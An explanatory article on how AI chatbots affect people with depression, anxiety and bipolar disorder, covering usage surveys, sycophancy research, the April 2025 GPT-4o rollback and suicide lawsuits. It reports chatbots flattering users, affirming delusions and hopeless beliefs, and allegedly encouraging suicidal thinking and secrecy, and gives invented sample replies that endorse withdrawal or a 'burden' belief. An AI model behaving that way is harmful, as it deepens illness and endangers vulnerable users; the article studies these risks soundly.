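# Risks of AI companions and chatbots for people with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder, including medication non-adherence

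## The conditions, their treatments and the chatbots people use

Depression, anxiety disorders and bipolar disorder affect hundreds of millions of people worldwide. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many of them have begun to discuss their illness with chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language. Some ask what a drug does or how to get through a panic attack. Others use the chatbot as a friend or a substitute for a therapist. Clinicians worry that a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes can reinforce thinking that is part of the illness and help persuade the user to stop the medication or therapy keeping them well. Researchers have looked for such harm in case reports, health records and tests where one language model plays a patient and another replies. They have also run trials of chatbots designed as treatment, some with good results.

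### The illnesses

Psychiatrists diagnose major depression when low mood, or a loss of interest and pleasure, lasts most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks, together with symptoms such as broken sleep, exhaustion, poor concentration and thoughts of death. People with depression tend to see their past as a string of failures and their future as hopeless, and these conclusions feel like facts to them. They go over the same failures repeatedly, a habit psychologists call rumination. They also stop doing things, such as answering messages and accepting invitations, and so miss experiences that might have contradicted their beliefs.

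In an anxiety disorder, fear is out of proportion to the danger and does not go away. People with generalised anxiety disorder worry about nearly everything. Those with panic disorder have sudden attacks of racing heart and breathlessness, then dread the next one. People with social anxiety fear being judged by others. In every form, the person expects a catastrophe, their body reacts as though it had begun, and they do something to feel safe. Often they avoid the situation, but they can also turn to reassurance seeking, which is repeatedly asking for confirmation that the feared thing will not happen. Both bring brief relief, but the person never finds out that they could have managed without avoidance or reassurance.

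Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is closely related to anxiety disorders, though the American diagnostic manual has placed it in a separate chapter since 2013. Obsessions are unwanted thoughts, images or urges, such as the thought of having left the gas on or of harming a child. Compulsions are acts or mental rituals, such as checking, washing or counting, that the person performs to quiet the obsessions.

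People with bipolar disorder have episodes of depression and episodes of mania or hypomania. Mania is a period of abnormally raised or irritable mood, with high energy and little need for sleep. It lasts a week or more, or is severe enough to need hospital treatment. Someone in a manic episode may sleep three hours and wake full of plans, talk too fast to interrupt, empty a savings account, or resign from a job to start a company. Hypomania is milder and can be pleasant and productive, so people seldom report it to a doctor. Many people with bipolar disorder spend far more time depressed than manic or hypomanic, and doctors often diagnose ordinary depression at first.

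A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it. Delusions are one sign of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can also include hallucinations and badly disorganised thinking. Psychosis is best known from schizophrenia, but it can also occur in severe depression and mania, where its content usually fits the person's mood. A person with psychotic depression may be certain that they have ruined their family or committed an unforgivable crime. A person with mania is more likely to believe that they have a special mission or have made a world-changing discovery. Hypomania excludes psychosis by definition, so an otherwise hypomanic episode with delusions is diagnosed as mania.

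Insight is a person's ability to recognise that they are ill and that their experiences may be symptoms. It varies in degree and changes over time. Someone who can describe their last manic episode quite accurately between episodes may insist during the next one that they have never been healthier, and so see no reason to take medicine.

### The treatments

Antidepressants such as sertraline treat depression, most anxiety disorders and OCD, and usually take weeks to work. In bipolar disorder, doctors are wary of prescribing them alone because they can trigger mania. Lithium, the oldest mood stabiliser, treats mania and prevents later episodes, but requires regular blood tests. Other mood stabilisers, such as valproate and lamotrigine, began as epilepsy drugs and mostly do more to treat or prevent one pole of the illness (mania or depression) than the other. Antipsychotics such as quetiapine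 and olanzapine calm mania and reduce delusions and hallucinations, and some also help with bipolar depression.

In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the patient and therapist identify the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going and test them, often through small experiments between sessions. In exposure therapy, the patient faces what they fear step by step, without escaping or performing a ritual, until the fear weakens.

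Several of these treatments require people to do things they would rather avoid. A person with bipolar disorder has to keep taking a preventive drug during months when nothing seems wrong, and a person in exposure therapy has to tolerate a fear that one comforting answer would relieve.

### Three kinds of chatbot

*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians on asking patients about their chatbot use, separates three kinds of system. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude help with many tasks and were not designed as a treatment. Companion chatbots such as Replika have a lasting character and are sold as a friend, partner or confidant. Therapy chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa are designed to deliver psychological treatment or exercises drawn from it. Hudon and colleagues warn against applying evidence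 about one kind to another, which matters because the older therapy chatbots worked quite differently from ChatGPT. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, describe the early Woebot and Wysa as mainly decision trees, with rules that determined what came next. Therabot, a newer therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, generates its replies freely, as ChatGPT does.

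In practice, the categories overlap. People confide in ChatGPT as others do in Replika, and they ask it for CBT exercises. But *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules for medical software do not apply to general-purpose chatbots, because companies do not market them as medical products.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

ChatGPT and most current companions use a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. They then adjust it, partly using people's ratings of its replies, which can also make it more likely to agree with users. The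 model does not ordinarily change during a chat. Instead, with each new message the software feeds the conversation so far back into the model, up to a size limit, so both the user's earlier words and the chatbot's earlier answers shape the next reply. Many products also have memory across chats. The software saves notes about the user, or searches old conversations, and adds the results to the text the model receives in a new chat. A belief that someone expressed in March can therefore affect an answer in June. The model usually receives only the user's own account, whereas a psychiatrist might notice that a patient has not slept, or telephone a relative.

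### How many people use them

Published estimates of how many adults use chatbots for emotional support or mental health range from a tenth to well over half. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that one in ten US adults uses them for emotional support. In the same survey, 4% of adults used them for companionship (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026), and one in five adults under 30 used them for emotional support (*1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) put use for mental health information or advice at 16%. For people aged 12 to 21, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports 19.2%.

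Higher figures come from *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) and a poll by the charity Mental Health UK, *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. Euronews (2026) reported the highest figure, from a survey by the insurer AXA and the pollster Ipsos.

| Survey | Respondents | Source of the sample | Use in question | Share |
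|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Pew's standing panel, a random sample of home addresses | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February–March 2026 | Random addresses and phone numbers | Mental health information or advice, past year | 16% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 US residents aged 12–21, November 2025 | RAND panel from random home addresses | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, ever | 19.2% |
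| *Current Real-World Use* | About 1,800 US adults | Sample balanced for age, sex and race, probably heavy on technology adopters | Mental health | 24% |
| Ueda and colleagues | 1,805 US adults aged 18–49, October 2025 | Commercial online panel with quotas | Mental health concerns, in a typical week | 35% |
| Mental Health UK | 2,000 people in the UK | Commercial poll by Censuswide | Mental health or wellbeing, ever | 37% |
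| AXA and Ipsos, via Euronews | 19,000 adults in 18 countries, January–February 2026 | Interviews by a market research firm | Mental health advice | Over 60% |

The random samples deserve more weight. Ueda and colleagues found that 35% of their respondents used AI for mental health every week, yet KFF found that only 28% of adults aged 18 to 29, and 18% of those aged 30 to 49, did anything similar in a year. Weekly use cannot be more common than yearly use, so the two groups of respondents must differ or have understood the question differently. Both explanations are plausible. The invitation to the Ueda survey described it as being about seeking help for mental health, and 70% of those who answered had ever seen a mental health professional. Ueda and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not represent the country.

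In the United States, probably between a tenth and a sixth of adults use chatbots this way, as do a fifth or more of young adults. Use is also rising. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*, an earlier survey of the same age group by McBain's team, found that 13.1% did so in February and March 2025, although its wording was slightly different.

### Use among people with a diagnosis

The best clinic-based estimate of chatbot use comes from Essen, Germany. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) asked every new patient at a university psychotherapy clinic over six months whether they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 812 who answered and had a diagnosis from a clinician, 30.1% had done so at least once. Anxiety disorders were more common among chatbot users (22%) than non-users (14%), and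 the difference remained after adjustment for age and sex. Depression was equally common in both groups, at 74%. The rate of chatbot use was close to 30% among patients new to therapy, patients who had finished it and patients still in it. Of the 197 users who answered a question about crises, 121 had turned to a chatbot during one, and two-thirds of those had found it unhelpful.

Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe reports in *Jeder dritte jüngere Mensch mit Depression nutzt KI als Psycho-Coach* (2026) that 35% of Germans aged 16 to 39 with depression talk to AI about their illness, and 10% do so in long, conversational exchanges. The foundation surveyed 2,500 people in that age range. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as mental health coaches*, Czaplicki, Rentzmann and colleagues add that the survey was representative and conducted online, and that 537 respondents self-reported a professional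 diagnosis of depression.

In the Netherlands, MIND's *Zorgelijk of kansrijk?* (2025) found that 38% of 771 people with experience of mental health complaints had discussed them with generative AI. Bernaerts and colleagues report that nearly 78% of the participants were women, which suggests that the sample was far from representative.

A higher figure in circulation, 49%, comes from *Large language models as mental health resources* (2026). That survey included only US residents with a continuing mental health condition who had used a language model in the past year, so the 49% is a poor estimate for everyone with a diagnosis.

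The evidence above does not cover bipolar disorder. Diel and colleagues report no bipolar group, and the German foundation asked about depression. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but the estimate is based on the content of chats and does not show which users have a diagnosis.

Clinicians may know little about their patients' chatbot use. Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed 276 Belgian adults who used chatbots for mental health, recruited through social media, newspaper articles and lectures. Of the 111 who were in psychological treatment at the time, 64% had not told their therapist that they used chatbots.

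### Why people turn to a chatbot

In the same Belgian group, 70% named the chatbot's constant availability as a reason for using it, 38% found it easier to talk to than a person, 33% said it was free or cheaper than professional help, and 26% valued anonymity. The participants were volunteers and most were content with what they used, so the order of the reasons is more reliable than the percentages.

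Cost and access to care matter most to people with little money or few ways to get care. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Among everyone who had used AI for any health question, physical or mental, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider or an appointment, rising to 38% among those under 30. In the UK, where National Health Service therapy is free, waiting is the barrier instead of cost. Healthcare Management's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reported that 24% of chatbot users in the Mental Health UK poll cited long waiting times, and another 24% were uncomfortable talking to friends or family.

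Interviews show more clearly how these reasons combine. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 US adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. The study recruited them through flyers, a TikTok video, and professional and community networks. Most had started with work or school tasks and gradually begun discussing personal matters. One could not afford $200 for therapy or even a discounted online service. Several had friends they could have called but did not want to be the one who always has problems, and one felt judged by any human listener, however kind. Most used the chatbot to fill gaps in their other support, including the hours when no therapist was available.

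Lack of access is only one reason people turn to chatbots. Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026), from a British charity unconnected with the Dutch one, reports a commissioned survey in which 60% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health did so instead of seeking formal support. Of that group, 18% said they could not get formal support and 31% said they preferred the AI.

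## When support becomes harmful agreement

Harmful validation means agreeing with a belief or plan that comes from a person's illness. A chatbot can be kind to that person and acknowledge the feeling behind the belief or plan without doing harm.

### The feeling and the belief

Empathy means understanding what someone feels and showing it. When therapists validate a feeling, they also tell the patient that the fear or despair makes sense, given what the patient has been through. This does not mean they accept the patient's conclusion. Someone can be polite without understanding the feeling or taking a position on anything.

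Clinicians who treat psychosis routinely distinguish between supporting a patient and agreeing with a delusion. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) describes the recommended approach as "non-collusive empathy". The clinician acknowledges how real and distressing the experience feels, avoids agreeing with the delusion, and steers the conversation towards coping, safety and professional help. Blunt contradiction is also risky, because it can make the patient defensive and damage trust.

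Suppose a person with depression tells a chatbot, "Everyone would be better off without me." The sentence expresses despair, but it also makes a claim about other people and may be a sign of suicidal thinking. Three invented replies illustrate the difference between support and harmful agreement.

Validation is harmful when, for example, a chatbot tells someone who believes they are a burden to their family, "It makes sense that you see it that way. You've needed a lot from your family, and it's thoughtful of you to notice." The tone is gentle, but the reply accepts that the person is a burden and praises them for seeing it.

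A chatbot could reply, "That sounds terribly painful. I don't believe they would be better off, and depression can make a thought like that feel like a fact. Are you thinking about ending your life?" This reply acknowledges the pain, disputes the claim and asks about suicide. The chatbot should then say how to reach a crisis line. A therapist might question the belief less directly, perhaps by asking what the person's sister would say, but would not agree with it.

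The reply "I'm sorry you're having a hard day. Thank you for sharing that, and I'm here whenever you want to talk" is polite but contains no agreement, so it falls outside the definition. It is still a bad answer because it ignores a possible suicide risk. The person may also take it as approval. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal conflicts and found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

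Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Writers on delusions and AI use the word loosely. *Characterizing the spiral* uses it to cover validating a belief, elaborating on it, gushing, and mirroring the user's emotion. Sycophancy does not always lead to harmful validation. A chatbot that told a depressed person how wonderful they were would be flattering them, but it would also be contradicting their low opinion of themselves.

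### How training on ratings produces agreement

Companies commonly adjust their chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices and score replies. The company then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. If raters choose agreeing replies slightly too often, the reward model scores agreement too highly, and the chatbot agrees more.

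*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests two reasons why raters might do this: an agreeing reply can feel more supportive, or the rater may share the user's mistake. The paper also explains mathematically how training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong habit in the chatbot. In the simplest version of the model, if raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons (odds of 1.5 to 1), each unit of training pressure multiplies the chatbot's odds of agreeing by 1.5. A chatbot that agreed with a false belief 20% of the time before training would agree 27% of the time after one unit and 65% after five. If it had started at 0.1%, it would still be under 1% after five units, so a chatbot that is highly reliable on the facts before training has some protection.

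Human ratings of chatbot replies show a modest bias towards agreement with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed pairs of replies that people had rated for Anthropic and found that, other things being equal, raters somewhat favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs. They also favoured truthful replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of ratings and found a less consistent effect. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where the user deserved agreement.

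Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models, which score replies during a chatbot's training, favour replies that agree with a user's mistakes. They took factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers selected the best-scoring reply from a growing number of candidates, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Training on ratings therefore pushes a model towards agreement on some topics and away from it on others. The study used quiz questions, so it is hard to know how reward models would have scored replies that agreed with a belief such as "my family would be better off without me".

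### Warmth, long conversations and memory

Developers also train chatbots to sound friendly, which can increase sycophancy even without ratings. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the content, then trained five models on the results. The warm models' error rates on factual and medical questions were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to 12 when the user also expressed an emotion. Sadness widened the gap more than any other feeling or circumstance added to the questions.

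Retraining alone did not cause the change, since versions of three of the models trained on cold rewrites of the same conversations mostly did as well as the originals or better. The warm models also refused openly harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who checked only for refusals would have missed the change. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes partly from human writing, in which people who want to be kind often soften the truth or tell white lies. They mainly tested questions with checkable answers and are unsure how large the effect would be in a product people use for support.

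Harmful agreement can get worse in a long conversation. If ten earlier messages have treated a suspicion as fact, the chatbot's next reply is likely to do the same. Aquilina and colleagues found signs of this in simulated chats. When the simulated user was delusional, long runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with fewer suggestions to seek help. The models differed widely. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of their replies, while three smaller open models did so in more than half.

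Once a chatbot has accepted a user's premise, its memory could carry that premise into a new chat, where the user no longer has to argue for it. The evidence for this is limited. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company has no evidence of a broad effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI wrote that account after the clearest case so far of a chatbot becoming more sycophantic. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described how ChatGPT then started to praise almost any idea, including harmful ones. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear to the company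 by Sunday 27 April. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a chat, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs-up ratings have a particular weakness because users are judging replies about their own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy than ratings from independent people.

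OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent this. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

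The case is good evidence that a training change can make a chatbot much more sycophantic within days of release, since the behaviour appeared with the update and receded when OpenAI withdrew it. It is weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings were the cause, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its statements how many users came to harm.

### What agreement does to people's judgement

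Cheng and colleagues have the best experimental evidence on how agreement affects people. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 11,587 queries and found that the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. The queries included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the community had ruled against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. They also gave the models statements about harmful acts, such as lying to an employer or forging a signature, and 47% of the replies that took a clear position endorsed the act.

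They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the other two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply.

| Effect of agreement, compared with disapproval | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | Imagined conflicts (1,605 people) |
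|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher | 43–62% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | 10% lower | 21–28% lower |

Participants also rated the agreeing replies as better, and those in the live chat were 13% more inclined to return to the agreeing chatbot. This gives companies a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy.

In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, the researchers varied both the verdict and the tone of the reply. A warm, human-sounding tone did not change how participants judged the conflict. This is compatible with Ibrahim and colleagues' findings, because their warmth training changed the substance of the answers as well as the tone.

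For people with a mental illness, the results are suggestive at best. Cheng and colleagues did not recruit patients, and they asked about opinions and intentions right after one exchange. They also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the gap may come from disapproval making people less sure of themselves. Approving of someone's actions is also different from agreeing with a symptom. The findings probably apply more directly to someone with mania who wants approval for a reckless plan than to someone with depression who already condemns everything they do.

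### The feedback loop

Dohnány and colleagues argue that the harm arises because the chatbot's faults and the user's reinforce each other, and that neither is enough to explain it alone. On the human side, they list confirmation bias (giving more weight to information that fits existing beliefs) and motivated reasoning (reasoning towards a comforting conclusion). People also tend to attribute understanding and intentions to anything that talks like a person. Chatbots, for their part, are sycophantic, readily take on whatever role the conversation suggests, and have design features that imitate a human companion.

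A loop can start when a user mentions a suspicion and the chatbot agrees in fluent, confident prose. The user takes this as the opinion of a knowledgeable outsider, becomes surer, and expresses less doubt in the next message. The chatbot's next reply builds on that message and is likely to go further. Dohnány and colleagues compare the result to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other.

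*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions, describes a mild case. A user asked ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. The chatbot called the user's feelings completely justified, said the colleague had been disrespectful, and praised the user's bravery in raising the matter. The user later decided that they had read too much into things and that following the advice would have escalated an imaginary dispute. Someone with paranoia or severe depression may find it much harder to step back like this.

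To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of the model GPT-4o-mini play a user and another play the chatbot in 300 ten-turn conversations. Each conversation began with the user wondering whether coworkers had deliberately left them out of a lunch. A third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. The more paranoid either side's message was, the more paranoid the other's reply tended to be. The user influenced the chatbot slightly more than the chatbot influenced the user (coefficients of 0.45 and 0.37).

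The simulation was limited because no human took part and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six characters, some of them inclined to feed paranoia. It shows that the loop can run between two copies of a language model. Research on people offers some indirect support. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a 2025 study by Glickman and Sharot found that repeated exchanges with AI systems can amplify people's biases, although those systems were not chatbots. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative and say that nobody knows how common the loop is.

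### Why the agreement is poor evidence

A user who treats a sycophantic chatbot as an independent judge can become more confident in a false belief. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that his colleagues are plotting to have him dismissed, when in fact they are not. He describes his suspicions to a chatbot, it agrees five times, and he treats each agreement as doubling the odds. The odds rise to 32 to 9, a probability of about 78%, though he has learned nothing new about his colleagues.

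Doubling the odds would be correct if the chatbot were twice as likely to agree when there was a plot as when there was none, and if each reply added independent evidence. If the chatbot would have agreed either way, its agreement is no evidence, and his estimate should stay at 10%. Real chatbots fall in between. If one agreed with 90% of true suspicions and 80% of false ones, five independent agreements would justify raising his estimate only to about 17%. Even that is too high, because each reply in a conversation builds on the last, so the agreements aren't independent.

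Some models seem to agree almost regardless of who is right. *When the market asks no price* cites a benchmark called ELEPHANT, in which models affirmed both sides of the same moral conflict in 48% of cases. Users may not notice, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the agreeing chatbot as objective, fair or honest. Agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

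### Agreement from friends and strangers

One objection is that people have always been able to find someone to agree with them. Friends take each other's side out of loyalty, and there is an online forum for almost any belief. In an experiment that lends some support to this view, Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people AI-written replies and told some of them that a person had written the reply. Agreement shifted participants' judgement by about the same amount whether or not they were told this, so a friend who always agreed might well do similar damage.

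Family and friends may correct a false belief, and clinicians learn to challenge one gently, whereas a chatbot can go on affirming it (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*). A friend may also remember the person's last manic episode and still be worried about a plan the next day. According to Dohnány and colleagues, chatbots tend to abandon a position too readily when the user pushes back, and a user who dislikes an answer can change the instructions or start a new chat. An online forum may be just as uncritical, but it seldom gives one person undivided attention in the middle of the night.

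It is unclear how much more agreeable chatbots are than friends. The human replies to general requests for advice in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists. Strangers are probably blunter than friends because they have no friendship to protect, so the 49% difference may exaggerate the gap between a chatbot and the friend someone would otherwise have called. But interviews by Vecchione and colleagues showed that some people have such friends and do not call them. If they confide only in a chatbot, no friend has the chance to question the belief.

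## Depression and anxiety: hopeless beliefs, reassurance and avoidance

Depression and anxiety disorders persist partly because of what people do to feel better. Someone with depression might cancel dinner with friends, and someone with an anxiety disorder might ask again whether a mole looks harmless. Both feel relieved for an hour or so. A chatbot can make it easier to cancel or ask again, often while sounding kind and sensible.

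### How depression persists

Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist who developed cognitive therapy in the 1960s, held that people with depression have negative beliefs about themselves, the world and the future. These beliefs tend to be global, so someone who misses a deadline might decide that they are bad at their job, and then that they are bad at everything.

Behavioural accounts of depression start with what people stop doing. For example, a person turns down an invitation because they are tired and don't expect to enjoy it. Refusing is a relief, but they get little pleasure from an evening alone, so their mood sinks further and the next invitation seems harder to accept. After enough refusals, friends may stop asking, and the person concludes that nobody likes them. In behavioural activation, a treatment based on this account, patients plan small activities and do them without waiting to feel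 like it, then compare what happened with what they expected.

### Agreeing with hopelessness and withdrawal

A chatbot can confirm a depressed person's beliefs just by summarising them. *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change* (Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan, 2026) describes "structured mirroring", in which a chatbot restates what the user has said and sorts it into themes without going beyond the user's own view. In the paper's example, someone is overwhelmed by their mother's decline, and the chatbot suggests that they feel both concern for her and fear about what it means for them. This might well help a person who is grieving, but a person with depression who describes ten years of failures could get back a tidy summary of how they let people down. They could easily mistake that summary for an outside opinion, even though it would rest entirely on memories chosen in a low mood.

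Chatbot replies can also endorse social withdrawal, for example when someone writes, "I told Priya I can't come on Saturday. I'd only bring everyone down, and I feel better already."

A harmful reply would be, "I'm glad you listened to yourself. You don't owe anyone your energy, and a quiet weekend might be just what you need." For a person who has cancelled every plan for two months, this encourages the habit that is keeping them ill and doesn't address their belief that they bring everyone down. The same advice would be reasonable for someone who had worked six days in a row.

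A more useful reply would acknowledge the relief, question the prediction and suggest a small way to test it: "I can see why cancelling was a relief if you'd been dreading it. I'm not sure you would have brought everyone down, though. Could you ask Priya if you can come for half an hour, and leave then if you want to?"

A third danger is that a chatbot romanticises suffering. If it tells someone that sadness makes them deeper than other people, recovery starts to look like a loss. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, tested this with language models playing the users. When a simulated user with depression wanted the chatbot to glorify their distress, the conversations became riskier and the chatbots did more to enable self-harm.

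Weilnhammer and colleagues call the general pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which replies that would ordinarily be supportive strengthen, turn by turn, the process that keeps the user ill. The idea fits what psychologists know about depression, but the evidence that chatbots set off such loops in depressed patients is limited. Surveys link chatbot use with depressive symptoms. However, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

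### Suicidal thinking

A chatbot's agreement is most dangerous when a hopeless person has come to want to die. If the chatbot agrees that nothing will improve, the person has one less reason to doubt that belief. If it also encourages secrecy, it cuts the person off from people who could keep them safe.

In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) found nine papers warning that chatbots are unsuitable for people at high risk, mainly because they may validate suicidal thoughts or delusions. The review also cites OpenAI's estimate, based on the company's own automated classifiers, that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thinking or delusions. The estimate does not measure how often ChatGPT makes this distress worse.

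The best-known allegation of such harm is in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their main allegations, according to Wikipedia's article *Raine v. OpenAI*, are that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods, and dissuaded him from telling his parents how he felt. The family is suing for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also argue that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology on conversations about self-harm.

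On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said in a blog post that its top priority was making sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse". It listed safeguards it hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services.

At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', to proceed together so that they could share evidence and legal rulings (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more and said the litigation could last years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In mid-October, lawyers filed four more private suits that they expected to join the group. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI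 separately on the same day, partly over claims that its products had promoted suicide or failed to discourage it (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

Diel, Torous and colleagues point out that lawsuits like these make untested allegations, which cannot establish what caused a death or how common such deaths are. Even a verdict for the Raines would establish only that OpenAI was legally responsible for one death.

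### Safeguards in long conversations

A safeguard that checks each message separately can detect an explicit statement of suicidal intent. It is less suited to a conversation that moves over several hours from a bad week at school to the conclusion that life is pointless, because no single message stands out. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots' replies became more concerning as conversations went on, though more gradually with depressed users than with manic or psychotic ones.

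It is hard to know how far this applies to ChatGPT's own safeguards. The simulated conversations lasted at most ten turns, and someone may exchange far more with a chatbot in an evening. Weilnhammer and colleagues connected directly to the underlying models, so their tests did not include all the safety software and memory features of the consumer products. They also instructed the simulated users to try to provoke a failure, so some of the increase probably came from growing pressure by the user.

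### Why reassurance and avoidance keep fear going

For example, a woman with OCD might leave for work and worry that she left the stove on. She texts her husband, he says it is off, and her fear drops within seconds. The relief makes her more likely to text him the next time. When she comes home that evening and there has been no fire, she credits his answer. Going back to check or never cooking at all would have the same effect.

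People who seek reassurance excessively want certainty more than comfort. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, an interview study, found that patients sought reassurance when they took unwanted thoughts, doubts or bodily sensations as signs of danger. They found seeking reassurance time-consuming and hard to resist. Some also wanted to pass on responsibility. For example, a woman whose husband had told her the stove was off would not feel entirely to blame if the house burned down.

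The standard psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention, in which the woman would cook breakfast, leave the house and not ask anyone about the stove. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain how clinicians' understanding of this treatment has changed. Older accounts emphasised that fear fades with repeated exposure. According to the newer theory, called inhibitory learning, the patient keeps the old association between stove and fire but forms a competing one between stove and safety. She learns most when her prediction is clearly wrong, so she has to remain uncertain long enough to find that out, and getting an answer after ten minutes would prevent this.

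### An answerer that never tires

Family and friends limit reassurance without meaning to. In Hepburn's interview *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?*, the Stanford psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude says that a partner who has answered the same question about the stove three or four times will eventually stop, and that the person asking begins to feel embarrassed. People don't feel this awkwardness with a chatbot.

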